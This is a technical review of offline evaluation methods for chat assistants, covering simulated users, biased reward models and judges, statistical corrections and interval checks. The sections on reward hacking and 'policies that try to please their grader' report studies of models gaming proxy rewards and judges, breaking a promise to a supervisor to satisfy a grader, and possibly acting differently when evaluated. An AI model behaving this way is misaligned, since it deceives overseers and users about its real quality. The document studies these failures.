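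ADWM's own results are also uncertain. Five of the six comparisons have very wide intervals and only five points each, all versions of one agent that takes a random action 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time. More random actions usually make an agent worse, so ranking the versions by their randomness would probably work about as well as ADWM. Developers usually need to compare policies that differ in less obvious ways. The paper tests only whether the estimated values are in the right order, not whether they are accurate. None of the tasks involves a human user, whose responses are much harder to predict than a shopping site's.

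### How simulated users differ from real ones

Recent studies have compared prompted language models with human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users as an "easy mode". In that study, 451 people and 31 simulators carried out the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%.

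This is partly because simulators gave more complete information. A simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a real one would write only that they need help with a return. Simulators were also more polite and less likely to blame the agent. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's.

The researchers combined behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. A prompt that described the known differences between simulators and people made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some ways, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The people in the study were paid to play assigned roles, so real customers may differ even more from the simulators,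 for example by giving up.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulated user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised GPT-4o's success rate on 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had always completed, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but within a difficulty level the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The overall averages were closer because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others.

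Tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation had a 39.0% success rate with people. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 0% in simulation and 30.8% with people. Chance explains some of this gap, because a task with a true simulated success rate of 20% would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

The size of the error also depended on the users' dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap from simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator that gives the right average for one group of users can therefore be badly wrong for another.

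Simulated users can write more like people without acting more like them. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave 12 language models examples of real users' messages to imitate. Messages from 11 of the models became closer in meaning to the real ones, but the models' feedback to the assistant did not consistently become more realistic. Simulated users can also know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people and simulated pupils show a "curse of knowledge". A bad tutor would look effective if the simulated pupil already understood the lesson.

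### Whether simulated users rank systems correctly

If simulated users raised every policy's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay correct. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested rankings with 909 conversations between people and nine assistants, on maths tutoring and document writing. It compared people's ratings of the assistants with a language model's ratings of the same assistants in simulated conversations.

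A plain simulator that reasoned before each message reached a rank correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each real user, taken from that user's conversation, raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the most useful part of the profile described how the user interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

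These correlations cover 27 points, because the researchers split each assistant's results by problem difficulty or document type. Part of a simulator's correlation can therefore come from predicting that some problems are harder for every assistant. For documents, people also rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so the result is little evidence of how well a simulator can compare assistants of similar quality.

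*AutoSim* (2026) shows how much harder it can be to rank systems that are close in quality. Its simulated users ranked 12 conversational search systems, and the paper compared their ranking with one by the US standards agency NIST. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order, was 0.66, so the rankings agreed on about 83% of pairs. Among the six closest systems, tau fell to 0.33 on the 2023 data, or agreement on about two pairs in three, but reached 0.87 on the 2024 data. A model that judged only whether the search results were relevant, without playing any particular user, did about as well on the main test, so the simulated personalities seem to have contributed little.

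How realistically a simulator behaves is only loosely related to how accurately it ranks systems. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested four simulators of search engine users. On one dataset, the simulator that a classifier could most easily tell from real users ranked ten artificial search systems most accurately, with a tau of 0.96. The one that looked most realistic reached 0.78. Across 48 runs, the classifier's results had almost no correlation with ranking accuracy (0.09). Those runs repeat the same four simulators on two datasets, and the simulated users only clicked on results, so the exact figure may not apply to conversation. Simulators that more closely matched how far down the page real users clicked tended to rank systems more accurately, with a correlation of 0.43.

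Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether existing tests of simulators detect serious faults. They used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things such as web apps and games. They then damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to accept broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. None of four existing sets of measures detected more than six of the ten faults, and none detected favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking.

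One fault made the simulator look better on some measures. The undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting its conversations short brought their average length closer to that of real conversations, although the simulated users now left before checking the work. The researchers designed new measures that detected all ten faults, but small amounts of favouritism remained hard to find. When 10% of the relevant conversations were biased, their best measure separated biased from unbiased sets barely better than chance.

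They also compared six simulators. The one from *SimulatorArena* agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, while their own simulator resembled real users most closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real users' reactions, which the reference ranking was based on, and the simulated ones, so shared labelling errors could have inflated the agreement.

Using several simulators can reveal whether a ranking of policies depends on one model, but *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of errors that simulators share, warns against treating their agreement as proof that the ranking is valid. If every simulated customer gives the order number in the first message, all the simulators will undervalue a policy that is good at asking for it.

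## What if the reward model misjudges the new policy?

A simulator that reproduced users perfectly would still leave the scoring to a reward model. Let $V_h(\pi)$ be the average score people would give the target policy's conversations, and $V_g(\pi)$ the average score a referee would give the same conversations. The error of any estimate $\hat V$ based on the referee's scores has two parts:

$$\hat V - V_h(\pi) = \bigl[\hat V - V_g(\pi)\bigr] + \bigl[V_g(\pi) - V_h(\pi)\bigr] .$$

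The left bracket is the estimator's error, and the right bracket is the reward model's error. More data, better weights or a better simulator can reduce the estimator's error, but even a perfect estimator returns exactly $V_g(\pi)$, which includes all of the reward model's bias.

Suppose users would give the logging policy 0.60 and the target policy 0.55, but the reward model gives them 0.70 and 0.80. Even a perfect estimator of the reward model's score would return 0.80 for the target policy, so developers would replace the logging policy with one that users like less. A larger log would only make the developers more confident in the wrong choice.

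*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows that a judge can make large errors even when the answers it scores stay the same. The paper changed only the examples in the judge's prompt. When most examples were accepted answers, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another. When most were rejected answers, the judge still tracked the human consensus. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

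A referee can be biased and still rank policies correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistakes with all of them. For pass-or-fail scores, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by the probability $q_1$ that it passes a good reply and the probability $q_0$ that it fails a bad one. If a policy's true success rate is $\theta$, the judge's average verdict is

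$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0) .$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time gets an estimated success rate of 60%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 84%. The judge shrinks the gap from 40 points to 24 but ranks the two policies in the correct order.

The ranking of policies can change if the reward model's error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two judges to mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the judges' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The quantity $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen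 with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other.

### Replies unlike those in the logs

A reward model learns from replies from earlier policies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on those replies and on a new policy's replies. If the new policy uses styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the training data, the reward model has to extrapolate.

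Even without extrapolation, the average error is larger for a policy that favours the kinds of reply the referee overrates, as we saw with ENIGMA. In the example above, the referee might be 0.05 too generous to short replies and 0.30 too generous to long ones. If 80% of the logged replies are short, its average error on the log is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.10 .$$

A target policy that writes long replies 80% of the time reverses the proportions, and the average error becomes 0.25. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that a proxy can be badly wrong close to the original policy, and optimisation can exploit this by making the overrated replies more common.

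### Policies trained against the same referee

Developers often train a policy with a reward model and then evaluate it with the same one. The training favors replies that the reward model overrates. Suppose the model's score for a reply is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. For replies picked at random from the log, the errors average zero, so comparing the scores with human ratings would show no bias.

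Now suppose a policy drafts eight replies and sends the one with the highest score. Its average score rises by about 0.20, but half of this increase comes from better replies and half from the reward model's error. Training changes the policy's probabilities instead of choosing among drafts, but it favours overrated replies in the same way.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a legal reasoning model was trained with a proxy reward that favoured surface features such as length, citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by an average of 87 words, and many ran up to the length limit. This proxy was unusually crude, but language-model judges can fail in a similar way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with a small judge,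 Qwen3-4B, quickly earned higher scores from it but improved only a little according to gpt-oss-120b, the larger model used as the standard.

Using a different judge to evaluate the policy is a partial safeguard, because that judge may have the same weakness. The same paper describes a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer happened to meet, which could lead a judge to penalise the competing answer. It also used such tricks to do well on Arena-Hard-V2, a separate benchmark.

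Moderate training against an imperfect reward model can still improve a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance (measured by KL divergence) and then fell. Past the peak, a higher score from the reward model used in training can accompany worse replies. An offline evaluation that uses only that model cannot locate the peak.

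### Policies that try to please their grader

Training can reinforce habits that exploit a reward model's errors, even if the policy has no notion of a reward model. A capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

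The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and the users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when its documents say that the grader wants $f$ and the other party does not, the measure is

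$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f) .$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference might have led the model to infer that users wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

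The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

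The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The result was less clear for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training.

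These results come from coding tasks and unfinished models, so they don't show how often deployed chatbots behave this way. But they suggest that training on rewards can make a policy more sensitive to what it predicts a grader will reward. For such a policy, a high score from a referee is weaker evidence that users would be satisfied. Changing the referee may not help if the policy can predict what the new one rewards. If the policy can distinguish offline evaluation from real use, it might also reply differently in each.

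### Prediction-powered inference

If people have rated some of the replies, developers can measure the referee's average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general statistical method. Let $g$ be the referee's score and $h$ the human score. With $N$ unrated replies $\tilde z_j$ from the target policy and $n$ human-rated replies $z_i$, the estimate is

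$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(z_i) - h(z_i)\bigr) .$$

In the running example, the reward model gives the target policy's replies an average score of 0.80. Its scores on the human-rated logs are 0.10 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.70. If the rated replies were a random sample of the target policy's own, this correction would be unbiased no matter how inaccurate the reward model was. Offline, however, the rated replies usually come from the logging policy. In the example, the reward model scores the target policy's replies 0.25 too high on average, so the true value is 0.55 and the corrected estimate is still 0.15 too high.

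Nothing in the calculation reveals this. For pass-or-fail scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a variance equal to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n} ,$$

where $p$ is the share of replies the referee passes, $d$ is how often it disagrees with people, and $b$ is its average bias. With 10,000 target replies, 200 rated ones, $p = 0.80$, $d = 0.16$ and $b = 0.10$, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. The true value is far outside it, and more ratings of logged replies would only narrow the interval around 0.70.

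The correction also cannot fix a wrong ranking if developers use the same rated log for every policy, because it subtracts the same number from each policy's estimate. In the example, the target policy still appears 0.10 better than the logging policy when it is actually 0.05 worse.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a setting $\lambda$ that controls how much the estimate relies on the referee. In this example, where people gave the log 0.60 and the referee gave it 0.70, the estimate becomes

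$$0.60 + \lambda\,(0.80 - 0.70) .$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method. The procedure chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, so $\lambda$ approaches zero when the reward model is uninformative. This is sensible when the rated replies come from the target policy. When they come from the logging policy, the estimate with $\lambda = 0$ is just the average rating of the logging policy's replies.

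A change in the true success rate can also make the correction wrong, even if the reward model's error rates stay the same. Suppose the reward model passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. On a log with a 50% success rate, its estimate is 0.60, which is 0.10 too high. On a target policy with a 90% success rate, its estimate is 0.84, which is 0.06 too low. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 0.10 measured on the log and return 0.74, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

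Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by solving the earlier equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)} = \frac{0.84 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.90 .$$

This correction works if the judge has the same error rates for both policies, on good replies and on bad ones. If the rates differ, it can make the estimate worse. In Fiedler's biology comparison, applying error rates estimated from one model's answers to both models put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts. PPI++, using labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points when its true lead was 4.8. Fiedler recommends doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor.

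### OTROPE

If the referee's error depends on the kind of reply, we can reweight the errors to match the target policy. In the running example, the target policy writes long replies four times as often as the logging policy and short ones a quarter as often. With these weights, the average error on the log is

$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0.30 = 0.25 ,$$

and the corrected estimate is 0.55. This is the doubly robust estimator for a single reply, with the referee as the prediction model. It needs the probabilities that both policies gave to each reply, which are often missing and produce extreme weights for long text.

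OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues' method, instead finds the weights by comparing embeddings. A referee first scores both the human-rated replies from the older model and the unrated replies from the target model. In the experiments, this referee was a group of small language models. An encoder then turns every prompt and reply into a vector, and principal component analysis shortens the vectors.

The next step uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If $c_{ij}$ is the distance between logged reply $i$ and target reply $j$, it solves

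$$\min_{\Gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} .$$

The method assigns each target reply's share of $1/N$ to logged replies, and $w_i$ is the total that logged reply $i$ receives. Since nothing else restricts the weights, the optimal solution assigns each share to the nearest logged reply. The version used in practice adds a smoothing term, which spreads each share over several nearby replies and makes the calculation faster.

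Finally, OTROPE adds the reweighted differences between human and referee scores to the referee's average:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(h(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr) .$$

If the embedding separates long replies from short ones, the long logged replies receive 80% of the weight, and the estimate is again 0.55.

The proof that OTROPE's estimate converges to the true value assumes coverage in the embedding space, meaning that a large enough log would contain something close to anything the target policy writes. It also assumes that the reward model's error depends only on the embedding and changes smoothly with it. This second assumption would fail if the reward model overrated confident wrong answers and the encoder placed right and wrong answers close together. Coverage could fail if the policy was trained against the reward model, because it might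 then write replies unlike any in the log. OTROPE would still match those replies to their nearest neighbours, however distant.

If the reward model becomes accurate, the estimate converges even with poor weights. Otherwise, convergence can be slow. The error bound shrinks with the number of ratings $n$ as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary. With ten directions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many ratings.

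Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences between pairs of replies. They defined a policy's value as the share of comparisons it won against a pool of other models. The table shows the average absolute error of each estimate on this 0-to-1 scale.

| Target policy and dataset | Stronger judge alone | PPI | PPI++ | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | 0.153 | 0.086 | 0.301 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
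| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chatbot Arena | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human replies, RewardBench 2 | 0.164 | 0.105 | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row, though on RewardBench 2 its errors varied considerably between repetitions. PPI++ did poorly on Chatbot Arena, probably because it leaned towards the older models' average rating.

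Both parts of OTROPE's formula were necessary. For the mixed policy in the last row, with 1,600 ratings, the error was 0.256 with the referee alone and 0.258 with reweighted human ratings alone.

The stronger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion parameters, while each small referee has under 15 billion. The researchers conclude that the correction lets weak referees match or beat a much stronger one. But they did not use human ratings to correct the strong judge's scores, so the comparison shows the value of the ratings more than that of small referees. Correcting DeepSeek's scores in the same way might have given an even better estimate.

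The choice of embedding also seems to matter more than the paper suggests. The paper describes results as generally comparable when the encoder is replaced with a count of words and word pairs. But with this change, OTROPE's error for GPT-4, with referees that voted by majority, rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's 0.105. OTROPE was best or tied for best in the other three comparisons.

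OTROPE evaluates single replies to prompts. Developers could apply it to a target policy's replies to logged conversation histories, but this would correct only the reward model's errors in scoring the next reply, not the effect of using histories that a different policy produced. Xiang and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work.

*PERRY* (2025) adapts prediction-powered inference to whole trajectories. The standard method assumes that unrated examples already exist, whereas PERRY must generate both the trajectories and their returns. For conversations, the correction would therefore have to account for errors in the simulated users as well as in the reward model.

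### When users choose which model to use

Accurate human ratings can also mislead if users choose which model they talk to. Suppose half of a service's users are experts, who rate everything 0.2 lower than beginners do. Beginners would give model A 0.9 and model B 0.8, while experts would give them 0.7 and 0.6. Over all users, A would average 0.8 and B 0.7.

Now suppose that 80% of experts choose A and 80% of beginners choose B. The averages in the log are

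$$A: \; 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.74, \qquad B: \; 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.76 ,$$

so the worse model looks better. If the log does not reveal who is an expert, a reward model trained on these ratings will learn that replies written in A's style are worse. Using the ratings to correct a referee would carry over the same bias.

Users' expertise is a confounder because it affects both their choice of model and their ratings. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses this by combining a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored inputs. The simulator regenerates the models' outputs but does not simulate users.

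Their main theorem states that the experiment and the simulator are together enough to determine each model's value. The experiment shows how users on average rate a given output for a given input, without the effect of self-selection. The simulator shows which outputs each model would produce. If $r^*(x,m)$ is the average rating of output $m$ for input $x$ in the experiment, the value of model $a$ for that input is

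$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\,[\,r^*(x,m)\,] .$$

Averaging over inputs gives the model's overall value. This result doesn't require the log, but the log can make the estimate of $r^*$ more precise when the experiment is small.

The theorem requires that the simulator reproduce what the models would write in use, and that the experiment cover the same kinds of outputs. Ratings must mean the same thing in the experiment and in use, and the experiment's inputs must be representative. A user's hidden characteristics must influence the output only through the input and the choice of model, if at all.

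### Comparing ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating ratings, using 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems. Each method recommended a system for each held-out article. A method's regret is how much lower its recommended summary scored than the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures are for a log of 2,000 ratings, and the last is an average over 48 settings.

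| How the method uses the data | Regret, 20 randomised ratings | Regret, 200 randomised ratings | Excess regret over the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools log and experiment (CVCI) | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 4.8% |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 7.9% |
| Corrects a log-based model using the experiment | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 8.8% |
| Corrects a log-based model using pooled data | – | – | 24.0% |
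| Fits the experiment using features learned from the log | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 77.6% |

The pooled method, which chooses how much to rely on the log by testing predictions on the experiment, did best overall. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment-only method, which ignores the log, did slightly better. Many of the differences are small, and those of about 0.003 may be due to chance. With 20 ratings, the experiment-only method's regret changed from 0.0170 to 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log, even though it doesn't use the log.

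The log-only method did well, so self-selection did little harm in this benchmark. Self-selection mattered more with a stricter score, under which each type of user cared mainly about one quality and only excellent summaries scored well. Average regret was then 0.038 for the experiment alone, 0.042 for the pooled method and about 0.048 for the log alone.

The best method also depended on what the score measured. On a coding benchmark, features learned from the log helped when the score rewarded small, well-targeted code changes. When the score depended only on whether the code fixed the problem, the method using these features had regret 0.0415 higher than that of the better of the log-only and pooled methods.

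Adding a doubly robust correction often made the estimates less accurate. For estimates of each summarisation system's average score, based on 100 to 800 randomised ratings, it reduced the log-only method's typical error from 0.048 to 0.039 but increased the experiment-only method's from 0.084 to 0.161. With 20 systems assigned at random, the correction multiplies each rating's contribution by 20, so it is noisy unless the experiment is large.

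No real users chose between models in these tests. The summaries came from real systems, but a language model scored them. The simulated log and experiment both used the same stored summaries and four artificial types of user. The results compare estimators under controlled conditions and do not test whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice.

At least one of those assumptions generally fails in a conversation, as Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge. An impatient user writes shorter answers or leaves early, which changes the rest of the transcript. This doesn't happen with a single prompt, where the user's impatience cannot affect the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. Rerunning the model on a conversation's opening message cannot reproduce the effect because it doesn't supply the user's later messages.

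The rating rule learned from the experiment also becomes biased. Suppose model A asks so many questions that only patient users finish its conversations, while everyone finishes model B's. A's completed transcripts then have high ratings partly because the users who rated them were patient. The rule will therefore predict too high a rating for a simulated transcript in which an impatient user answers all of A's questions.

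Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of the models in the experiment by their average ratings over all assigned users. But these averages use only the experiment's conversations, so they are imprecise if the experiment is small and provide no estimate for a policy that was not part of it.

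## How can an estimate be checked before it is relied on?

A randomized experiment measures the value of only the policies it includes. Developers who want to release a policy that no experiment has included have to decide how much to trust an offline estimate of its value, and they usually start with the interval around that estimate.

### What an interval should cover

A method for computing 95% intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. Each repetition would collect new logged conversations, refit the value function, density ratio or simulator to them, and retrain the reward model on new human ratings. An interval that ignores any of these sources of variation is too narrow.

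The human ratings can be the largest source of error in an estimate. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the interval ran from 0.65 to 0.75, mainly because only 200 replies had human ratings. Counting only the sampling error from the 10,000 unrated replies would have given an interval from 0.69 to 0.71. Neither interval contains the true value, 0.55, because the ratings came from a different policy.

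Developers often calculate intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new log of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and repeat the whole calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Refitting a language model 1,000 times takes a lot of computing, so many developers keep it fixed and leave out that part of the uncertainty. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) resample the scores of 4,832 test cases 10,000 times. They note that their intervals exclude randomness in the replies and the scoring model, and uncertainty in the formula that turns scores into predicted live effects.

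Turns from the same conversation are not independent, since a user who is annoyed at the third turn is often still annoyed at the fourth. If each conversation has $m$ turns and the scores of any two have correlation $c$, the variance of the average score is

$$1 + (m-1)\,c$$

times what it would be for independent turns. With 100 conversations of ten turns and $c = 0.5$, this factor is 5.5. The 1,000 turns are worth about 182 independent ones, and an interval based on resampling turns would be less than half as wide as it should be.

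Resampling should therefore draw whole conversations, as in *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing dialogue models. If some users have several conversations, it should draw users instead and keep all of each user's conversations together. Ozolcer and Bae resampled their 23 coaching sessions, but these came from only seven people, so the intervals probably understate how much the results would change with other users.

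Resampling also cannot produce replies that are missing from the log. Suppose the support assistant asked a clarifying question in all 100 logged conversations, half of which succeeded, and a referee predicts that immediate answers would score 0.6. For a target policy that answers immediately 80% of the time, the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.58$. Every resampled log contains only clarifying questions, so only the first term varies, and the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.60. The true value could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, because the log has no data on how often immediate answers succeed.

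*PERRY* shows how badly intervals can fail when a model fills such gaps. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the target policy's true value was −0.56. Treating invented trajectories as real data gave an interval only 0.008 wide, which did not contain the true value. PERRY's method corrects the invented returns with reweighted real ones. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 96 to 98% of repetitions across four tasks, but the sepsis interval was 1.19 wide. Bootstrapped importance sampling, which uses no invented data, gave an interval 1.48 wide for sepsis and slightly narrower intervals than PERRY on two of the other tasks.

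PERRY also needs accurate logging probabilities. In an inventory simulation where the logging policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091, errors of 0.01 in most of these probabilities reduced the share of intervals containing the true value from 96% to 90%. Errors of 0.02 reduced it to 82%.

### Measuring an estimator's accuracy

To find out whether an estimator works, researchers apply it to policies whose values they already know. They can then measure its absolute error, its rank correlation with the true values, or its regret, which is how much worse the policy it ranks first is than the best one available. Suppose two estimators score the same four policies:

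| Policy | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| S | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Estimator A ranks the policies correctly, so its regret is zero, although all its estimates are at least 0.30 too low. Estimator B has an average error of only 0.03, but it ranks R first, so its regret is 0.10.

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study aimed at healthcare, does not report squared error because estimates only need to correlate with true values for choosing among candidates. But developers usually also compare the chosen candidate with the deployed policy, whose value they know from its own users. If that value is 0.65, estimator A's figures suggest keeping the deployed policy, although R and S are both better. Scoring the deployed policy with the same estimator would help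 only if its error there were similar to its error on the candidates, which is unlikely because the log covers the deployed policy much better.

If developers plan to test several top-ranked policies live, the bad ones among them matter too. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, construct two estimators with identical squared error, rank correlation and regret. One underrates good policies, while the other overrates bad ones and would expose users to them in a trial. They propose dividing the best shortlisted policy's gain over the logging policy by the standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' true values. This measure is flawed because unusually good policies also raise the standard deviation and so count as risk. A shortlist with true values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 gets the same score as one with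 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, although users would be better off in a trial of the second.

Many tests of estimators compare only five policies. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of these have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with the true order, so a useless estimator reaches 0.8 about 7% of the time. Among ten useless estimators with unrelated errors, there is a 50% chance that at least one will reach it. ADWM's correlations of 0.90 had intervals reaching down to 0.11, also because so few policies were compared. With 20 policies, a correlation of 0.8 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts, but the test would still be easy if the policies were all versions of one agent with different amounts of added randomness.

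### A checking procedure

Developers can set aside part of the log, use the rest to estimate the logging policy's own value, and compare the estimate with the average return of the held-out conversations. A large difference suggests a fault in the value function, the simulator or the estimated logging probabilities. *PERRY* suggests choosing some of its settings this way. Passing this check is weak evidence that estimates for other policies are accurate, because the log may cover those policies less well. Importance sampling with known probabilities passes automatically, since every weight is 1. In the tutoring study, the estimate for a policy that copied the tutors was close to their actual return, but the same evaluator estimated an implausible 58% gain for another policy.

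A harder check is to predict a live result that is already known. ENIGMA's leave-one-agent-out tests do this by estimating the value of a policy that users have already tried, with that policy's own conversations removed from the log. Li and colleagues ran a larger check of this kind on Meta's deployed assistant, although they used next-reply scoring instead of an off-policy estimator. Each candidate model answered the same 4,832 logged prompts, and a classifier predicted from each reply whether the user would return for a new session within six hours. A formula then predicted the change in engagement from the difference between two models' average scores and three other inputs, including whether the candidate was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current model.

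The researchers kept the formula unchanged and compared its predictions with the results of later live experiments. They counted a prediction only if its interval excluded zero, and treated it as correct if the live effect was significant in the same direction. On 113 comparisons from eight experiments, the formula had an F1 score of 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier alone. F1 combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of significant effects that were found. The classifier predicted the wrong direction 31 times, and the formula zero times.

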